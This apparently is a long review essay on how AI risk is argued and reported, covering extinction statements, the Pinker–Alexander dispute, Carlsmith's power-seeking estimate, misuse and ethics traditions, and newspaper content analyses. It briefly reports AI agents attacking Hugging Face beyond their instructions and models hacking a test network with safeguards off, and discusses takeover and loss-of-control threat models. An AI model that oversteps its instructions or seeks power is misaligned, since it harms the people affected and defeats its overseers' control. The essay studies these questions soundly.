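| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Dangers from economic obsolescence to extinction | Companies aim to build superintelligence | Wrong without scientific agreement and public consent | Prohibition until both exist |

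The extinction statement is vague about both cause and remedy, which probably helps explain who signed it. Someone who blamed AI companies for being reckless could sign it, and so could the head of an AI company.

The 2025 statement would prohibit less than the pause letter would have paused, although "prohibit" sounds stricter. The letter was aimed at every system stronger than GPT-4, which by now would include all leading models. The statement would leave existing AI in use and forbid only superintelligence, but nobody can say in advance exactly which training run would cross that line. Yudkowsky and Soares deal with this by setting the limit on chips very low, which would also stop a great deal of harmless work.

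### Whose harm, and how fast

Critics complain that the existential-risk framing leaves out who gets hurt. Extinction would affect everyone, but before it happened some people would lose jobs or political influence long before others. A ban would hurt some people too, such as patients waiting for the cures that Amodei hopes for. The 2025 statement partly answers the complaint, since it lists the loss of livelihoods, civil liberties and dignity among the dangers.

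The lack of named victims is harder to remedy. An advocate for people wrongly rejected by a lending program can introduce one of them to a journalist. Nobody can do that for an extinction that has not happened, so writers invent scenarios, such as *AI 2027* or the long story of a runaway AI called Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A vivid scenario helps readers understand how a disaster could unfold, but each added detail makes that exact sequence less likely. Critics who attack the details and readers who are persuaded by them both overlook this.

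Critics also say the framing leaves out slow damage. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh addressed this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which first appeared in 2024. A "decisive" risk is an abrupt catastrophe, usually a takeover by a superintelligence. An "accumulative" risk builds up from smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure software, surveillance and economic disruption. These harms weaken institutions and reinforce one another until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. A large cyberattack, for instance, would do far more damage in a country where citizens no longer believed official warnings and the government was already struggling with mass unemployment.

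If Kasirzadeh is right, people who fight bias or disinformation may also be reducing existential risk, and a ban on superintelligence would leave part of the danger in place. But "existential" can lose its meaning if it applies to every harm that might contribute to a collapse. Societies have survived a great deal of propaganda and unemployment, so someone who calls a present harm an existential risk should explain why the damage would keep accumulating and why people could not repair it.

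Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe another slow route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). According to the summary in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), they fear that several parts of society could drift away from human influence. For example, companies might replace workers because AI is cheaper, and governments that no longer depended on those workers' taxes might give them less attention. This would not require a collapse or an AI rebellion. The complaint about slow damage therefore applies to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, but not to everyone who warns of existential risk.

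### What AI researchers expect

Advocates often support their case by citing the people who build AI. In 2024 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". He adds that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

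The question covers both extinction and disempowerment, so a researcher who expected people to survive as powerless dependants could give the same answer as one who expected them all to die. So it is wrong to report that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction.

Answers also vary with the wording. Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers several versions of the question in 2023. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Among the 1,321 people who answered the version that mentioned disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very large numbers. If more than half chose 10% or above in 2024, the median at least doubled in a year, but differences in who replied may explain some of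 the increase.

The choice of respondents can strongly affect survey results. In an extreme case, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience of a Harvard event on the subject, and the median answer was between 40% and 60% even before the event. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most, and researchers who answer a survey about AI's future may also differ from those who ignore it.

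Knowing how AI works does not make researchers good forecasters of its effects. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, though they did better than superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions. This is some reason to take short timelines seriously, but it does not show that the experts also underestimate the danger, which depends on whether people can control the systems they build.

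The survey does show that serious concern is common in the field. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that in a more recent survey of AI researchers, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Many critics think AI companies gain from talk of extinction. The science writer Philip Ball regards it as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else, according to the summary of his *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Such criticism grew in September 2026, after Amodei called for a slower pace and Musk backed him. Alexander distinguishes three motives that critics suspect. The companies may want to advertise their product, since an AI that could kill everyone would seem capable of office work. They may also want to draw attention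 away from present harms, which is called the distraction hypothesis, or to bring about regulation that protects the largest companies from competitors.

The most common suspicion is about regulation. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, explains regulatory capture as a company taking control of the officials who enforce a law it cannot get rid of. The columnist's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argues that the companies don't need to capture a regulator if they design the rules themselves. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow, in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products* (2026), suspects that the companies want relief from competing with one another and protection from China.

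Alexander calls all these stories "clearly false" and gives three reasons. Experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. The company leaders who issue warnings were worried before they had companies. And a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

The survey supports his first reason, since he describes most of the respondents as academics with no company affiliation. He also cites Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton had worked at Google until 2023. Better evidence comes from people who risked or gave up money for their views. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing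 Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried, and he runs a $3 billion AI company.

Alexander's second reason is persuasive within its limited scope. He links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei, then working outside the technology industry, debated the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. Neither man's AI company existed yet, so neither can have invented the fear to raise its value.

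A sincere belief can still benefit the person who holds it. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account of events at OpenAI in 2017, when Amodei hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Concern about safety and commercial ambition existed in the same firm, and may sometimes exist in the same person. The economist Tyler Cowen takes this view in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026). He agrees that the usual model of regulatory capture does not fit, and thinks each leader sincerely believes the world would be better off if his own company won. Cowen advises readers to believe these leaders when they plead altruism, even though "obvious selfish motives also happen to align with their plans".

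Whether a self-interested plot would be foolish depends on what the companies ask for. A general warning costs them little and may impress investors. Safety standards cost more, but a rich company can afford them more easily than a start-up can. A prohibition would destroy the most valuable part of the business. Altman and Amodei signed the sentence about a "global priority" in 2023 but did not join the call for prohibition when it appeared in 2025. Self-interest could explain that choice, but so could Amodei's stated belief that a company or country that stopped alone would hand the lead to someone worse. The charge of self-interest makes little sense against Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to close down the work on which the companies have staked their future.

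People who reject the conspiracy can still worry about the companies' influence. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's September proposals "relatively toothless", although they included giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands, which could be true even if every warning were honest. People who worry about AI also bear some responsibility. *What just happened?*, an essay posted on a forum for them, faults their community for hardly criticizing the leading AI companies until recently.

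As with the optimists' financial interests, none of this settles whether the claims are true.

### Is the reasoning mistaken?

The psychologist Steven Pinker attacks the argument itself. He has doubted stories of AI takeover since *Enlightenment Now* (2018). On September 20, 2026, Alexander challenged him to a public debate, which Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thinks such debates reward clever put-downs rather than truth. He accepts that AI has real dangers but considers most scenarios of doom "preposterous", including the paperclip factory. Alexander answered in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker wrote about the subject again at length in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

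Pinker's main objection is that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that can keep growing until it becomes omniscience. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment, however clever it is.

Alexander replies that his argument needs no theory of intelligence. He considers GPT-6 plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, expects later versions to be more intelligent still, and says nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of the human level. He also cites research on animals and on successive AI models, in which different mental abilities tend to rise together, so that a model that translates better usually writes better sonnets too. Finally, he reviews Pinker's past doubts about AI. In 2022 Pinker sided with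 the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had pointed out that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to two others, which GPT-4 could do. A year later Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially.

Alexander makes the stronger argument about the growth of AI's abilities, but Pinker's point about experiments still holds, and it resembles Amodei's argument about what would limit a "country of geniuses". An AI that could prove any theorem would still have to test a virus in a laboratory. The need for experiments makes the rapid takeover in some scenarios less plausible. But an AI could still defeat people without being omniscient, if it were better than they are at the things that decide such a conflict.

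The second dispute is about motives. Pinker has long mocked the idea that a clever tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, presented a November interview with him by asking whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. Readers on the Alignment Forum complained in a discussion of an earlier debate, *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling*, that Pinker had overlooked instrumental convergence. They have a point, because Bostrom's argument does not require a lust for power. A system may seek resources simply to finish its task.

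In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker also found it absurd that an AI smart enough to take over the world could misunderstand an instruction. Today's models usually understand what people mean, which partly supports his view and makes a disaster caused by an overly literal reading of an order seem less likely than it did in 2014. But a system can understand an instruction without following it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

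Pinker's third objection concerns probabilities. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical account of the dispute by Robbins (2026), he dismisses estimates like Alexander's, which run from one in five to one in three, as "moods with decimal points". The range of expert estimates supports him, since measurements of the same thing should not differ so much. LeCun's is 0% and Yudkowsky's is above 95%, while Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, went from 20% to 80% between 2021 and 2023. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, describes how physicists asked before the first atomic test whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They could calculate that it would not, because they understood the nuclear reactions well, but nobody has equations of that kind for AI.

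A related complaint is that the argument depends on too many steps. In a 2023 comment that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprinted, Pinker described a chain of reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another". Long chains do reduce probabilities, but the result need not be negligible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did the multiplication in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked how likely each of six steps was by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

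- People can build advanced AI that plans and acts on its own: 65%.
- They have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
- Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive: 40%.
- Some of the unsafe systems seek power in harmful ways: 65%.
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
- The result is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Each figure is a judgement that a critic could dismiss as a feeling. But to bring the 5% below one in a thousand, the critic would have to cut it about fiftyfold and explain why one step is very unlikely or why several are less likely than Carlsmith estimated.

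According to Robbins, Pinker is also reassured that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply. Alexander expects people to hand control of both to AI voluntarily, because it will manage them better. If he is right, this protection will weaken as AI becomes more useful. But a society could keep certain systems under human control, as armed forces do with nuclear weapons, and accept some inefficiency.

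Pinker and Alexander disagree less than their tone suggests. In Robbins's account, both regard AI as dangerous and want governments to regulate it. Pinker favours a state-backed industry body and holding companies liable for harm, whereas Alexander wants limits on computing power. Liability requires someone to survive and sue, so it suits accidents and misuse much better than extinction. Limits on computing power would make sense even if the risk were only a few per cent, provided they worked and did not cost too much.

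## Misuse and present harm in their advocates' own texts

People who warn about misuse or present harms can usually name someone to hold liable, as Pinker wants, but they name different people. Security researchers worry about criminals, terrorists and hostile governments that use AI to harm others. AI ethics scholars worry more about the companies that sell AI systems and the banks, employers and police forces that use them lawfully. Public debate often merges the two groups, but some of their remedies conflict.

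### The security tradition

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) gave the misuse framing its standard form. Its 26 authors, including Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote it after a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. They examined the deliberate use of AI to undermine the security of individuals, groups or a society, and looked only about five years ahead.

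Their main argument is about costs. A fraudster can cheaply send a crude email to a million people, but it fools very few of them. A "spear phishing" message, which seems to come from a friend or colleague and mentions details of the victim's life, works much better. But it takes hours of skilled work, so it is profitable only against rich or important targets. If AI does the research and writing, criminals can send tailored messages to everyone, including people who previously had too little money to be worth targeting, and may not even need to speak the victim's language.

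Brundage and colleagues also expected attacks that people could not carry out unaided, such as imitating a voice perfectly or steering a swarm of drones. Attackers could also exploit flaws in AI systems, for instance by altering a few details of a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Someone who sends a machine to kill need not be present or look at the victim, and may therefore be more willing to kill.

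The authors called AI "dual-use" because a program that finds weaknesses in software is equally useful for repairing them and for breaking in. They asked whether this might make a better public story than the familiar "robot apocalypse" and "automation boon", so the misuse framing was partly a deliberate alternative to those two.

### How the International AI Safety Report sorts risks

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, took advice from a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries. They sort the risks by how the harm comes about:

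- Malicious use: someone uses AI to do harm. This covers scams and other crime, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions: a system fails or does something its makers did not intend. These range from a chatbot that invents facts to a loss of control.
- Systemic risks: AI spreads through society and changes it, even if each system works properly. Examples are lost jobs and a decline in people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

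European Union law uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

This scheme classes loss of control as a malfunction, an extreme case of unreliable software. That makes it easier for governments to discuss, because nobody has to believe that a machine could hate people. But "malfunction" is an odd word for what Bostrom fears, a system that pursues the wrong goal extremely well.

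The categories also classify harm by how it happens, not by who is to blame. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something OpenAI had not asked for, so the attack counts as a malfunction, but Bonta could accept that and still sue OpenAI for negligence. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control strictly, as a situation with no clear way of regaining control, and write that current systems cannot cause this. Their evidence stops before December 2025, seven months before the attack, but the attack would not meet their definition because Hugging Face shut the intrusion down.

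The first edition, in January 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition omits these subjects to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, and is meant to complement other assessments, such as the work of a scientific panel at the United Nations. A leading international assessment therefore no longer covers several of the subjects that matter most to the ethics tradition, although it still covers job losses.

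### Do the security texts let developers off?

People who focus on malicious actors may overlook both the company that built the tool and systems that act on their own. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out the latter. They excluded unintended harm, and also races in which competitors with no bad intentions neglect safety, but called such threats "real, important, and urgent". Eight years later, Bengio and colleagues give loss of control its own section, and the omission is no longer typical of the tradition.

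The charge about developers is mostly wrong, even for 2018. Brundage and colleagues recommend, as one of their four main proposals, that AI researchers consider misuse when choosing what to work on and warn the people concerned when they can foresee it. They also propose studying protection for whistleblowers, and ask whether researchers should delay publishing some discoveries. They recognize that incentives can be wrong. For example, people whose personal data leaks from a company usually cannot improve its security, so regulation may have to give the company a reason to do it.

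Bengio and colleagues devote one of their three chapters to risk management, much of it done by developers. They report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, that most such measures are still voluntary, and that competition can lead companies to put speed before safety.

The security texts treat developers as the people best placed to prevent harm and rarely blame them for causing any. Brundage and colleagues mention liability only briefly. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, which helped make their work acceptable to many governments but leaves readers to decide who should be liable when a voluntary promise fails.

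### The evidence on misuse

Everyday crime is the best-documented form of misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that people use AI for scams, blackmail and fake sexual images of real people, but that there is little systematic data on how often this happens. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists harms to rights, physical safety and economic assets, using incident records up to August 2026 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD draws these records from news reports, so they partly reflect what journalists noticed.

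According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy…* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help or a planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model never succeeded. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result shows what a criminal might do with an unprotected copy of such a model against a company that was not paying attention, but it does not show that customers can do the same with the public version.

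In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, showed the dual-use problem outside the laboratory. The flaws could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. Tredger (2026) explains in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* that researchers had suspected a weakness in 2024 but could not work out how anyone would exploit it. Researchers then found a way with the help of OpenAI's models. According to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell*, OpenAI said that AI had found the problem before attackers did. That claim is fair for the method of attack, but people had suspected the flaw itself two years earlier.

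The defenders then lost part of their lead. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that someone leaked the details before the planned announcement, and that security companies saw attempted attacks before PHP released its patches. The first reports of these attempts did not establish how many organisations attackers had broken into, according to *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). By October 26, SC Media UK had reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers but no mass exploitation. Optimists can cite the case as proof that AI helps defenders, and pessimists can answer that one leak nearly cancelled the advantage. The case does not settle whether attackers or defenders will benefit more, which Bengio and colleagues had described as uncertain in February.

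The best public evidence on AI and biological weapons is a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They gave 77 of them leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no human guidance and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The researchers used a virus not known to cause disease, and ran the models without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

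Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. Other measures slightly favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% managed to grow cells, against 55.3% in the other group, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, again with a wide margin of error.

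AI did not help more partly because the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences or chemicals. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, presumably because videos can demonstrate manual techniques. Newer models may make fewer mistakes about sequences and chemicals, but manual skill will remain an obstacle for longer. The trial tested models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date, and it provides little evidence about how much AI would help a trained biologist with one difficult step. The results are a good reason to distrust claims that chatbots had already enabled beginners to make weapons in 2025, but they are weak evidence that the risk will be low in 2027.

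### The ethics tradition

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades* in 2018, the same year as *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. None misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Companies had sold the programs without checking, or without caring, whether they worked equally well for everyone, and no criminal was involved.

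Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender extended the criticism to language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), written with two colleagues. They argued that ever larger models use a lot of energy, learn prejudices from the internet and mislead readers by sounding as if they understand. They recommended that developers consider these problems first, document their data and ask whether a project suits the people it will affect. Gebru left Google in a dispute over the paper. She says the company fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. Many people in the field thought the episode illustrated the argument, because a company had tried to control research on the dangers of its own products.

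When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, the four authors replied that harm from AI follows from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat promises of utopia and warnings of extinction as two versions of the same hype, since both make the product look immensely powerful. This is why many in the tradition dislike sentences in which software acts. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Freire, Nahon and colleagues point out that even the verb in "ChatGPT says" leads readers to imagine a speaker with intentions. They prefer to call some systems "agentic tools", which can act somewhat independently towards goals that people set. The term would suit the Hugging Face attack, because it leaves room for the agents to have done something unplanned without making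 them morally responsible for it.

Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, extend the criticism from companies to whole countries. They fear that rich countries and their companies will write the rules for AI and that everyone else will have to live with them. They use the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination, in which someone can restrict other people's choices arbitrarily, whether or not those people notice. A company may do this by accident if, for example, most people can't afford to build their own models and must use foreign ones, along with whatever assumptions about family, gender or knowledge those contain. Gwagwa and Mollema propose an international agreement that gives poorer countries and marginalized groups a say in what counts as a benefit or a harm.

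The table applies Entman's functions to both traditions.

| Function | Brundage and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Ethics tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Attacks become cheaper, more precise and harder to trace | The most capable systems bring crime, malfunctions and social disruption | AI already harms people, especially those with little power |
| Cause | Malicious people can easily obtain a dual-use technology | Abilities grow faster than evidence and safeguards | Companies and institutions put profit or convenience first |
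| Judgement | Attackers are guilty, and researchers have a duty to foresee misuse | Little explicit judgement | Unjust, whether or not anyone meant it |
| Remedy | Better security, cooperation and more careful publication | Several layers of protection, but no policy recommendations | Accountability, regulation, a say for those affected, and sometimes refusal |

Gwagwa and Mollema mention superintelligence and the paperclip scenario, although critics usually complain that the ethics tradition leaves out AI's future abilities. They then turn to a "more realistic, less dystopian" worst case. They expect Western AI to become as hard to avoid as the internet. This forecast is about dependence, and it would hold even if the models never improved.

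Bender and Gebru doubted future abilities rather than overlooked them. They described a language model as a system that strings words together according to probability, without reference to meaning. A reader who used this description to predict what models would achieve would not have expected them to help prove the Riemann hypothesis. In a 2024 article on what they call the TESCREAL bundle, a group of ideologies behind the pursuit of human-level AI, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything. They urged engineers to build systems for defined tasks instead. Yudkowsky and Soares want a similar remedy, although Gebru and Torres reject nearly all of their reasoning.

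Critics who omit AI's abilities, or say that it does not work, will find it hard to warn people about AI that works well for an employer who wants to replace them or a government that wants to watch them. Many of the tradition's concerns become more serious if the optimists are right.

### The distraction hypothesis

In June 2023, four weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared talk of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand. They wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

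The columnist Natasha Lennard renewed the charge in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), after Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026. She called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid harms that people already know about. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Her version is stronger than *Nature*'s in one respect. It does not depend on what the executives believe, since even a sincere warning can distract from existing harms.

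The hypothesis is most convincing when applied to a limited resource, such as attention, money or legislative time. A minister who uses an interview to talk about extinction does not have to explain why a benefits office used faulty software. A foundation or government that hires people to study superintelligence cannot spend the same money on investigating landlords or lenders. Lennard adds that the people who profit from AI will probably profit from investment in AI safety too. A parliament passes few laws on technology in a session, and members who have voted for one about the most powerful models may feel that they have dealt with AI.

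Each version requires evidence that the resource would otherwise have gone to present harms. Lennard's own examples weaken the version about attention. If opposition to data centres and classroom AI kept growing through three years of warnings about extinction, the warnings did not distract the public much. She could answer that this opposition prompted the executives to speak up, but the call for a slowdown also came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and timing alone cannot show which of these mattered.

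The better evidence for distraction concerns institutions. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias. A year later, Bengio and colleagues dropped bias and privacy from their assessment. With a limited budget or page count, both set present harms aside, but they did so at least as much to focus on cyberattacks and weapons as on superintelligence. If this is distraction, the misuse framing contributed to it too. Critics miss this when they treat misuse and present harms as a single "real" risk.

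Brundage and other security researchers complained in 2018 that work on AI and society had paid more attention to unintended problems, such as biased algorithms, than to deliberate attacks. Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction complain that companies fix small, embarrassing faults and then present their models as safe.

### Replies to the charge

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) answered *Nature* directly in *Big bang, low bar*. He starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone may safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Managers had overruled engineers who warned that cold weather could make the shuttle's seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophe of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual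 risk at about one in 100.

Price suggests that the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone is at most that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in 10 million. The median estimate of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers is 500,000 times as high. The comparison is very crude, as Price admits, since airlines fly every day and humanity would take this risk only once. But even a much more generous limit would be far below 5%. He concludes that people who want to dismiss the danger carry the heavier burden of proof because they must be almost certain, and that *Nature*'s editors lacked the expertise for such certainty.

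Price considers the objection, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", that this rule would let anyone block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. He replies that the problem arises with tiny probabilities, whereas many experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny. His argument is a good answer to an editorial that told people to stop talking, but it is less helpful for dividing a budget, because a risk can deserve serious attention without deserving most of the money. Anyone applying the rule also has to consider the downsides of precautions. Research into loss of control costs little compared with the possible damage, but a ban that delayed cures for decades would be a very harmful mistake if the danger turned out to be small.

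Another reply is that worries about AI usually reinforce one another. Someone who learns that a company released a biased product has more reason to doubt that it can control a dangerous one. Survey experiments, including those by Hoes and Gilardi, have found no sign that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought the distraction had not happened, either in individuals' opinions or in campaigners' influence on policy. In his view, campaigners for safety and for ethics had often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, though they were unwilling to cooperate.

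Price likewise thinks that choosing between near and distant risks makes both harder to address, because the same institutions will have to govern both. Some measures help with nearly every risk. Independent audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection can expose a biased product, a careless security test or a model that deceives its makers.

The traditions do conflict over openness. Brundage and colleagues ask whether companies should keep the technical details of some systems private and let customers use those systems only through a controlled service. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for download, and that users can more easily remove its safeguards, but also that such models help people with few resources. Gwagwa and Mollema see dependence on a few foreign providers as itself the harm. Brundage and colleagues recognized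 part of this problem in 2018, warning that relying on technology giants for protection would concentrate data and power. If a government allowed only a few vetted companies to offer the strongest models, it would hinder criminals but also give those companies more of the power that writers in the ethics tradition want to limit.

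## What newspapers print: content analyses and journalists' sources

Most people learn about these arguments from the news, not from the advocates' own essays, books and reports. Reporters and editors decide which claims to pass on and whom to quote. Researchers have been counting what newspapers print about AI for about a decade, and they have found that most articles are about companies, their products and what AI already does, contrary to the common impression that the press alternates between promising salvation and predicting doom. Warnings of extinction made up a small part of the coverage until at least October 2024, when the most recent of the large counts ends.

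### How a content analysis works

In a content analysis, researchers turn a set of articles into numbers. They usually get their sample by searching a newspaper database for a phrase such as "artificial intelligence". They then write a codebook, a list of questions about each article with rules for answering them. One question might be whether the article mentions job losses, with a rule for whether a joke about robot journalists counts. Coders, often graduate students, read the articles and record the answers.

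The results of a content analysis shouldn't depend on who read which article, so researchers have several people code the same articles and check how often they agree. The plain percentage of agreement can mislead when a subject is rare. If two coders each label one article in ten, at random, as mentioning extinction, they will agree about 82% of the time, because both leave 81% of the articles unlabelled and both label 1%. Most studies therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide the result by the largest possible improvement on chance. If two careful coders also labelled one article in ten each and agreed on 91% of the articles, their score would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want about 0.8 and sometimes accept 0.7.

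Software can process far more articles than students can. A topic model groups words that tend to occur near one another, and a researcher then names each group. It can find subjects that nobody thought to put in a codebook. But researchers can't tell from a group such as "replace", "workers" and "displaced" whether the articles predict mass unemployment or dismiss it. More recently, researchers have given a codebook to a language model and checked a sample of its answers by hand.

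Human coders and software can disagree about whether the same articles favour AI. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) analyzed 1,588 articles published in eight newspapers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland from November 2020 to November 2022, after excluding the more than a third of search results that mentioned AI only in passing. Eleven trained coders read the articles, and a topic model that also measures positive and negative wording analyzed them separately. By both methods, the most common frame was practical progress, meaning AI's usefulness or danger in everyday life, and the least common was ethics. However, the coders judged most uses of the progress frame to be favourable to AI, while the software classified most as critical. Zai and colleagues think the software misclassified articles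 because it ignored context. An article about a program that detects cancer early, for example, is positive but contains many negative words.

Even a perfect count of articles would not show what readers take away from the news. Readers may skip an article or disbelieve it, and a front-page investigation usually counts the same as a short item on page 20. A count also cannot show whether the coverage is accurate, or whether newspapers write too much or too little about extinction, because the right amount depends partly on how likely extinction is.

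### Before ChatGPT

An early American study found that newspaper coverage of AI was most often about business and slightly favourable. For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), Chuan, Tsai and Cho searched *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *USA Today*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *New York Post* from January 2009 to September 2018. They found 2,485 articles, more than half of them in *The New York Times*, and randomly sampled 399 in proportion to each paper's and each year's share. Business and the economy was the main topic of about 35% of the sampled articles. About 53% mentioned at least one benefit of AI, and 48% mentioned at least one risk.

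Chuan and colleagues also rated how specifically each article discussed a risk or benefit. Reporters were more specific about misuse, ethical problems, lost jobs, privacy and technical flaws than about any of the benefits. They were vague about threats to human existence and technology running out of control, as one would expect, since these dangers have no victims to interview. The share of articles that mentioned ethics rose from 8% in 2017 to 27% in 2018, but most of these only raised a general worry in the headline, introduction or last paragraph, without discussing it.

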